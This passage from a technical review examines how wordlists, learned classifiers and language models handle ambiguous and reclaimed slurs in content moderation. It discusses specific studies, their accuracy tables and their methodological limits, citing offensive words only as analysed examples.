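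### Real posts with reclaimed slurs

HateCheck's reclaimed slurs appear in sentences written to be clear. Chance and Chang instead tested four moderation systems, four general language models and Perspective on the 300 real or realistic posts from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. The language models were mostly from 2024, including GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, so the results don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

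The classifiers' agreement with the majority of annotators ranged from slightly below chance (−0.10 on Cohen's kappa) to 0.30. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one. A wordlist containing the three slurs would have done almost exactly the same. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so the wordlist would have been right 41% of the time, compared with 37% for WildGuard.

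This comparison puts WildGuard at a disadvantage because its developers built it to detect harmful requests to chatbots, and the posts weren't requests. But platforms do reuse such models for other tasks.

The test may also make the other systems look worse than they are. The annotators often disagreed about these posts, so even an excellent model could not agree closely with the majority label. The annotators were also asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt for the language models left this out. A model that treated the author as an outsider could give a sensible answer and still be marked wrong.

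### Ways to weaken the shortcut

Developers can adjust a bare wordlist only by changing its entries, so they have to treat "prick" as either always toxic or always harmless. They can avoid that choice with a learned classifier by giving it better examples or instructions. This is a good argument for learned models in principle, but the evidence that each remedy works is mixed.

In the invented forum, the second researcher could balance the training data by adding 293 more harmless comments containing "prick", for a total of 300 of each kind. The best single score for the word would then be 0.5, and the loss would be 416 instead of 33. Learning the context could therefore reduce the loss by much more.

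Dixon and colleagues added harmless text to the training data containing identity words that were over-represented in toxic comments, and reported less bias without a loss of overall quality. But this method requires developers to know which words need balancing. Detoxify was trained partly on data from Jigsaw's competition on this bias, and its documentation still includes a warning about bias against minorities.

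Developers can also train a model on sentences written to break the shortcut, including those in the test suite HateCheck. *Checking HateCheck* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022) found that a model trained this way improved mostly on tests of the same class as those it had trained on. It also got worse at classifying ordinary hate speech data, a sign that it had overfitted to HateCheck's style. Training on a few hundred sentences about needles might therefore improve how a model handles needles but not much else. Developers who train on a test suite also need a different one to measure whether the training worked.

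A prompt can give a language model a definition or policy without retraining it. Gligorić and colleagues found that teaching models the difference between using and mentioning a word helped with counterspeech. Chance and Chang gave their models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use and got less consistent results. Gemma 2 corrected more labels than it made wrong, while Llama 3 and WildChat, a model trained on chatbot conversations, generally did the reverse. The new prompt also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the targeted group, so some of the gains may have come from that assumption rather than the definitions.

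ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved the most. When the researchers specified in its policy that reclaimed language was not a violation, its F1 for detecting reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. A program that called every post reclaimed would score higher, with 59% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 0.74.

The average probability of a violation that ShieldGemma assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Because the averages moved apart, Chance and Chang may be slightly too pessimistic when they say that the model became more lenient in general without getting better at telling the two uses apart. But it also became more likely to let real abuse through.

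Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which explicitly protects people on the basis of sex. Hy4's excess rate of missed hate against women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points, a change small enough to be due to chance. For immigrants, the rate rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, because the definition doesn't list them and Hy4 began to treat them as unprotected. Wang and Song present this as an inconsistency in how models follow definitions, but on immigrants Hy4 was following a plausible reading of its instructions. The fault lay at least partly in the definition, which omitted a group the test suite covers. Policy writers can introduce errors in much the same way as wordlist writers.

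Some moderation models, including WildGuard and Meta's LlamaGuard 3, don't offer this option, so Chance and Chang could not use a prompt to change how these two models treated reclaimed slurs.

Labelled examples in the prompt can be more informative than definitions. In *AfriHate* (2025), a study of hate speech and abuse in African languages, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 61.9 with no examples to 70.8 with 20. Several open models gained about 20 points from the first five examples and only about 3 more after that. The study measured general classification, so it doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, came from telling word senses apart. Still, labelling 20 sentences is far less work than labelling a training set.

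## Using a list to find the word and a model to decide its sense

A wordlist is cheap to run but can't distinguish the tenant's use of the word as an insult from the nurse's use of it for a needle. A language model usually can, but running one on a million comments is slow and expensive. Several research groups have therefore combined the two, using a list to find sentences that contain a potentially offensive word and a model to classify whether the word has its offensive sense in each.

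In the invented forum, 300 of the 1,000 uses of "prick" are insults, so a list that flags every use has a precision of 30%. Suppose a model then judges each flagged use correctly 90% of the time. It keeps the flag on 270 of the insults and on 70 of the 700 harmless uses, which raises precision to 270 / 340, or 79%.

Using the model lowers recall, because it can dismiss matches but can't add any. If a share c of toxic sentences contain a listed word, and the model keeps a share t of those, recall is c × t. If a list catches 60% of toxic sentences and this model keeps 90% of those, recall would be 54%. Checking matches is worth the lost recall for "prick" but not for "asshole", which causes few false alarms even without the model.

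### One Greek word, step by step

The Greek vocabulary of Liartis and colleagues includes "αδελφή" (adelfi), which means "sister" or "nun" but is also a slur. Someone could use the word to mean "sister" in a Greek tweet that says, "My sisters work at the hospital."

1. The program reduces each word of the tweet to its dictionary form, so "αδελφές" (sisters) becomes "αδελφή".
2. It looks these forms up in the vocabulary and finds the entry "αδελφή".
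3. It sends a language model the tweet, the word, a description of the word's harmless and offensive senses, and the characteristic that the slur targets, which here is sexual orientation.
4. The model names the sense that fits the tweet, considers whether it is the hateful one, and gives a verdict with an explanation of under 100 words.

The model should choose the sense "sister" and dismiss the match. If the tweet instead used the word to tell a friend "don't be such a sissy", the model should flag it. Liartis and colleagues count this use as derogatory even when nobody in the conversation is gay, because it repeats a stereotype about gay men.

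When the sense is hard to determine, their instructions tell the model to assume a harmless one. This is reasonable if a false accusation is worse than a missed slur, but some sites would want the model to assume an offensive one.

With their first prompt, the model tended to flag every match, which made using it pointless. They then required the model to name the word's sense before judging it, and told it not to flag quotations, because it had been flagging news headlines. Both changes seemed to help, but they checked only small samples by hand.

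### What a definition adds

The Greek system depends on giving the model a description of each sense. Hoeken, Zarrieß and Alaçam (2024), in *Hateful Word in Context Classification*, tested whether definitions help. Their dataset, HateWiC, contains 4,029 example sentences from the English Wiktionary. The sentences cover 826 terms for people, each with at least one sense that Wiktionary's editors labelled offensive or derogatory.

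Three annotators read each sentence and the dictionary definition of the word as used there. They rated that meaning as not hateful, weakly hateful or strongly hateful, and the researchers merged the last two ratings. All three annotators agreed on 60% of the sentences, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45. They split three ways over "silly bugger", said of a man who had lost his keys. Since they all had the same definition, they disagreed about how hateful the word was rather than what it meant.

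For 319 of the 1,888 senses, the majority of annotators found the word hateful in some sentences and not in others. One example is "carrot cruncher", which means someone from a rural background. All three annotators called it harmless when a speaker used it about themselves and strongly hateful when a speaker directed it at someone else. For these senses, identifying the sense correctly is not enough to decide whether to flag the sentence.

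Hoeken and colleagues then trained small classifiers on embeddings from several models. The table gives the accuracy with HateBERT, and the last two columns give it separately for senses that always got the same majority verdict and senses that didn't.

| Input to the classifier | All sentences | Same verdict every time | Mixed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word in its sentence | 75% | 82% | 55% |
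| Dictionary definition only | 78% | 91% | 44% |
| Word in its sentence and dictionary definition | 80% | 91% | 49% |
| Word in its sentence and generated definition | 76% | 84% | 55% |

Adding the dictionary definition raised accuracy from 75% to 80%, and from 71% to 77% for terms the classifier had not seen in training. However, on senses judged hateful in some uses and harmless in others, accuracy fell from 55% to 49%, and a classifier given only the definition did worse than chance. This is probably because a classifier trained on a hateful use of "carrot cruncher" learns to treat the term's definition as hateful, and then misclassifies the harmless use.

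The overall gain probably also overstates what definitions would add in practice. Wiktionary's editors had already placed each sentence under the right definition, whereas a moderation system would have to choose the definition itself. When Hoeken and colleagues had a small language model write a definition from the sentence, accuracy was only one point higher than with no definition.

Separating senses seems to be easier than judging how hateful a sense is. The larger of Dinu and colleagues' two sets of English tweets tests only whether an ambiguous word is derogatory. The same method with generated definitions was right 90% of the time on that set, compared with 82% for Dinu and colleagues' best model.

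Hoeken and colleagues also tried to predict each annotator's own rating by giving the classifier that person's age, gender and ethnicity. This hardly changed overall accuracy, but it raised accuracy from 40% to 49% for ratings that went against the majority.

### Passing the sense to a second classifier

Knowing a word's sense isn't always enough to tell whether the whole message is abusive. Muti and colleagues therefore used the sense as extra information for a misogyny classifier. They collected 1,200 Italian tweets, 50 for each of their 24 ambiguous words, and labelled the word's sense and whether the tweet was misogynous.

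They trained two copies of AlBERTo, a Transformer for Italian tweets. One classified the word as derogatory or not, with an F1 of 0.82, and the other classified the tweet as misogynous or not. They tried two ways of passing the word's sense from the first model to the second. Concatenation adds a note about the sense to the end of the tweet, while substitution replaces the ambiguous word with an unambiguous one. For example, "balena" becomes "grassa" (fat) if it is an insult and "cetaceo" (cetacean) if it refers to the animal.

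The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for misogynous and non-misogynous tweets. The last column shows the scores when the program used the annotator's sense labels instead of the model's.

| Method | With the model's sense labels | With the annotator's sense labels |
|---|---|---|
| No sense information | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Concatenation | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Substitution | 0.77 | 0.87 |

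Both methods reduced the number of tweets wrongly called misogynous, from 25 to 16 with concatenation and to 21 with substitution. But the test set had only 96 tweets, so the small difference in F1 is no reason to prefer substitution.

With perfect sense labels, the gain would have been about twice as large, partly because the sense labels and the misogyny labels overlap so much. All 28 misogynous tweets in the test set contain a derogatory use of the word, as do 18 of the 68 others. In tweets chosen for their ambiguous words, most of the difficulty is in finding the sense. A program that called a tweet misogynous whenever the annotator had marked the word as derogatory, and ignored the rest of the tweet, would have a macro F1 of 0.80.

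Muti and colleagues also tested both methods on two older sets of 1,000 Italian tweets. Their words appeared in 34 tweets in one set and 192 in the other. On those tweets, concatenation raised F1 by three and four points, while substitution didn't help. Neither method changed F1 by more than a point over the complete sets, because few of the tweets contained the words.

Substitution can damage the sentence. In the researchers' example, "squalo balena" (whale shark) becomes "squalo cetaceo" (cetacean shark), although a whale shark is a fish. They also replaced "acida" with a word for "sour" that doesn't work in phrases such as "sour cream".

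A wrong sense label can also cause an error in the second classifier. One tweet mocked a "balena" in very short shorts for calling herself a victim of the patriarchy. The classifier labelled the tweet correctly without any sense information, but both enriched versions got it wrong when the sense model labelled the word harmless.

### Museum records in five languages

The group behind the Greek example had already used the two-step design on a much larger scale. *Don't Erase, Inform!* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that looks for outdated or offensive terms in the catalogues of museums, libraries and archives. The tool leaves the text unchanged and shows readers an explanation of the term.

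Its vocabulary has 687 terms in English, German, Dutch, French and Italian. Curators and researchers compiled it with more than 60 members and allies of affected communities, and marked about a quarter of the terms as ambiguous. "Race", for example, can refer to a supposed division of humanity or a running competition. The editors worked on each language separately. They included "queer" on the English list but not the Italian one, because Italian borrowed the word more recently and only with a positive meaning.

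The tool reduces words to their dictionary forms, splits German and Dutch compounds into their parts, and ignores matches inside names. It calls a language model only for terms marked as ambiguous. This saves time, but the model never checks a term that the editors wrongly considered unambiguous.

| Version of the tool | Precision | Characters per second |
|---|---|---|
| List only | 70% | 15,112 |
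| List and name filter | 71% | 15,092 |
| List and language model | 86% | 787 |
| List, name filter and language model | 87% | 813 |

To measure precision, 145 curators, researchers and community members voted on the tool's matches in about 3,700 texts. The share of flags that were wrong fell from 30% to 13%. This is the most direct evidence that the second step works, since the rows differ only in the model and the name filter.

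The test can't measure recall, because the researchers found most of the texts by searching for terms on the list. It also doesn't measure how many genuine matches the model dismissed, and a model that dismissed most of them could be nearly useless despite excellent precision.

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues compared seven small and medium-sized models. Every model had a precision of at least 95% in French and Italian, which have few ambiguous terms on the list, but precision ranged from 42% to 76% in Dutch, which has many. Larger models were not always more precise. Two models with 8 billion parameters reached 88% across all five languages, while one with 24 billion reached 86%.

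Europeana, a website for European cultural collections, has run the tool on more than 7.9 million records and now displays over 77,000 annotations. If the tool is as precise there as it was in the test, about 10,000 of these annotations are wrong. The real number could be quite different, because the researchers gave rare terms more weight in the test than they have in the catalogue.

### A second route without a list

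Like any list, the museum tool's vocabulary misses offensive text that contains none of its terms. In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis and colleagues therefore run two checks on every text.

The list route works as in the example of "αδελφή", with separate vocabularies for English, French and Greek. The model checks every match, not just the ambiguous ones, because a quotation or reclaimed use can make even an unambiguous slur harmless. In the other route, a model reads the whole text without a list and decides whether it attacks people because of their identity. The system flags the text if either route does, and if both do, a model merges the two explanations.

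The researchers chose 600 English, 400 French and 600 Greek tweets. Three annotators from a pool of 18 labelled each tweet. All 18 work with organisations on subjects such as hate speech and digital rights. At least one annotator said "yes" and another said "no" for 29% of the English tweets, 22% of the Greek and 10% of the French.

They ran the system with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a large model from early 2025, and with much smaller models based on Llama, including one adapted to Greek. The table uses the majority labels. "Model alone" means the route without a list.

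| Language | Model | Recall, model alone | Recall, both routes | F1, model alone | F1, list route | F1, both routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Claude | 76% | 89% | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| English | Llama-based | 78% | 82% | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| French | Claude | 86% | 91% | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| French | Llama-based | 53% | 73% | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Greek | Claude | 87% | 92% | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
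| Greek | Llama-based | 75% | 86% | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.84 |

Between 81% and 100% of the list route's flags were correct, but it caught only 29% to 36% of the hate speech. Adding it to the other route improved F1 in five of the six cases and left F1 unchanged in the sixth.

Which model gained more from the list differed between French and English. In French, the small model gained 14 points and Claude gained 2. In English, Claude gained 6 points and the small model gained none, because the extra hate speech the small model caught came with too many false alarms.

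The improvement also depends on how strictly hate speech is defined. If only tweets that all three annotators called hateful count, the list route slightly lowered Claude's F1, from 0.64 to 0.62 in English and from 0.58 to 0.56 in Greek. It flagged more borderline tweets, which count as mistakes under this stricter definition.

One problem with the comparison is that the two routes had different instructions. Liartis and colleagues told the model working without a list to ignore slurs unless they were directed at a person or group because of identity, while the list route was supposed to flag a slur even in "don't be such a sissy". The model alone therefore missed some tweets by following its instructions. The researchers tried asking it to look for derogatory terms as well, and say that this helped slightly but did not match the combined system. They give no figures for this version, though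 it would have been the fairest baseline.

They also didn't ask the model about the matched words without giving it the descriptions. Such a test would show whether the gain came from the information in the vocabulary or just from asking the model a second question about a suspicious word.

The results also do not show how often the model chose the right sense. The scores are for whole tweets, so if the model misread "αδελφή" in a tweet that was hateful for another reason, its flag still counted as correct.

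### Words missing from the list

A model used without a wordlist can catch a slur that a list would miss, but only if the model knows the slur or can work out its meaning from the sentence. This is hard with new slang. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, collected 974 Chinese expressions that look harmless but have acquired a toxic meaning. For instance, "Android" can now mean a low-grade person, in contrast to people who own Apple phones.

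SeTox can search the web when it meets an unfamiliar expression. It uses a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained to decide when to search and to base its verdict on the results. The trained model caught 92.9% of 490 toxic sentences containing such expressions, compared with 62.1% for the original model and 5.9% for Perspective API.

Searching the web is a promising way to find words that nobody has listed yet, but the test conditions made it easier. The researchers included an expression in their collection only if its toxic meaning appeared on the first page of Google results, so a web search was almost sure to help. An insult known only in one school or chat group would be much harder to look up. SeTox also had the advantage of 484 training sentences built from the same collection.

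### Senses missing from the dictionary

A word can also be on the list without a usable description of its senses. Liartis and colleagues found less than a tenth as many candidate terms in Wiktionary for Greek as for English, although Greek has a long tradition of dictionaries. Most of the 200 languages in Toxicity-200 will have less coverage. The descriptions also go out of date as words change, as Franzese and colleagues found with "snowflake" and "curry". Wiktionary's editors were slow to record some reclaimed uses, so several of the descriptions Liartis and colleagues generated treated those uses as derogatory until someone corrected them.

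Programs can't yet fill these gaps reliably. *Generating Concept Lexicalizations via Dictionary-Based Cross-Lingual Sense Projection* (2026) compares several ways of finding the words that express a given sense in French, Spanish, Chinese and Urdu. Coverage and precision varied between the languages, and results were weak for Urdu. The task was also difficult for the ChatGPT baseline.

Even with good descriptions, a model may choose the wrong one. *Inspicio* (2026) summarises studies in which models such as GPT-4o came close to specialised systems at identifying word senses but did worse than expert annotators, especially on rare or subtle senses. *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs* (2026) adds that models often misread specialist terms and do better in languages with more training text. Most of this evidence comes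 from models at least two years old, and current ones are probably better. But slurs are often rare words with subtle senses, so it is especially risky to assume that a model will interpret them correctly.

### Slower checks and less certain explanations

The second step can add a lot of time, as it does in the museum tool. At the speeds in the table, checking the 690 million characters that the researchers used for timing would take about 13 hours with the list alone and nearly ten days with the name filter and language model. The ten-day figure is for a single graphics card, with the model reading only the ambiguous matches.

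If 2% of a million comments contain a listed word, the two-step design needs 20,000 calls to the model. Adding a route without a list, which checks every comment, requires another million. The parallel design in *Explain the Flag* handles words missing from the list, but it loses most of the saving that was a reason for using one. A site with little money could use a cheap learned classifier for the comments without a match, but Liartis and colleagues didn't test this.

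The verdict is also harder to inspect. A reviewer can still see which entry matched and read its description, but can't see why the model chose one sense over another. The model does explain its choice, and annotators rated the content of Claude's explanations at 4.2 out of 5 in English, 4.5 in French and 3.4 in Greek. The Greek explanations scored lower partly because more of the flags were wrong, and the explanations for those flags used irrelevant details to justify them.

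A plausible explanation may not be the real reason for a verdict. Chance and Chang found that giving models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. A description from a vocabulary could likewise make an explanation sound better informed without making the verdict more accurate.

Corrections are also less predictable than edits to a plain wordlist. Someone who rewrites the description of "αδελφή" has to retest the model to find out whether it now classifies sentences about nuns correctly. Chance and Chang cite evidence that even changes to a prompt's punctuation or capitalization can alter a model's performance.

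### Do lists still help large models?

The gains for Claude in *Explain the Flag* suggest that a wordlist can help a large model, at least one from early 2025. Liartis and colleagues argue that the true benefit is larger than their scores show, because large models already know the common slurs and a list helps most with rare or new ones. This is plausible, but they didn't report results for rare terms separately.

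El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, rewriting toxic sentences politely, in *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*. They searched each sentence for listed words and named the matches in the prompt. They tested 15 languages, with lists ranging from 133 entries for Hindi to 141,000 for Russian. Their main score combines how harmless the new sentence is, how well it keeps the original meaning, and how closely it resembles a human rewrite.

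| Model | Score without the listed words | Score with them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Aya-101, after training on the task | 0.42 | 0.45 |

El Attar and colleagues conclude that the models don't easily recognize what counts as toxic unless someone points it out. Their results for GPT-4.1-mini don't support this very well. Its sentences were less likely to be harmless when the prompt included the listed words, scoring 0.74 compared with 0.82 without them. The overall score rose because the model kept more of the original meaning and wording. But the prompt with the list also included an instruction to keep the meaning and style, while the shorter prompt only had an instruction to detoxify the sentence, so even this improvement may not be due to the list.

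The Aya-101 comparison is fairer because that model had learned from examples what a good rewrite looks like under either prompt, and it gained only 0.03. In all these tests, most matches were a few very common swear words, which a large model can recognise with little help from a list.

A list should help more with coded language. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) uses a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, expressions with an innocent public meaning and a hidden one for insiders. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 a definition of "dog whistle" and asked it to find and explain the dog whistle in a sentence, it got both the expression and the meaning right 40% of the time. A glossary would have supplied both, and the model would only have had to decide which meaning the writer intended.

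Newer models detect much more of this vocabulary. Without outside help, GPT-4o caught 56% of the toxic Chinese sentences that Cui and colleagues collected, while a preview version of the much newer Gemini 3 Flash caught 92%. That is only about five sentences fewer than SeTox caught with its web searches. A list or a search will probably add less and less for established slang, and be most useful for insults that people invent after a model's training ends.
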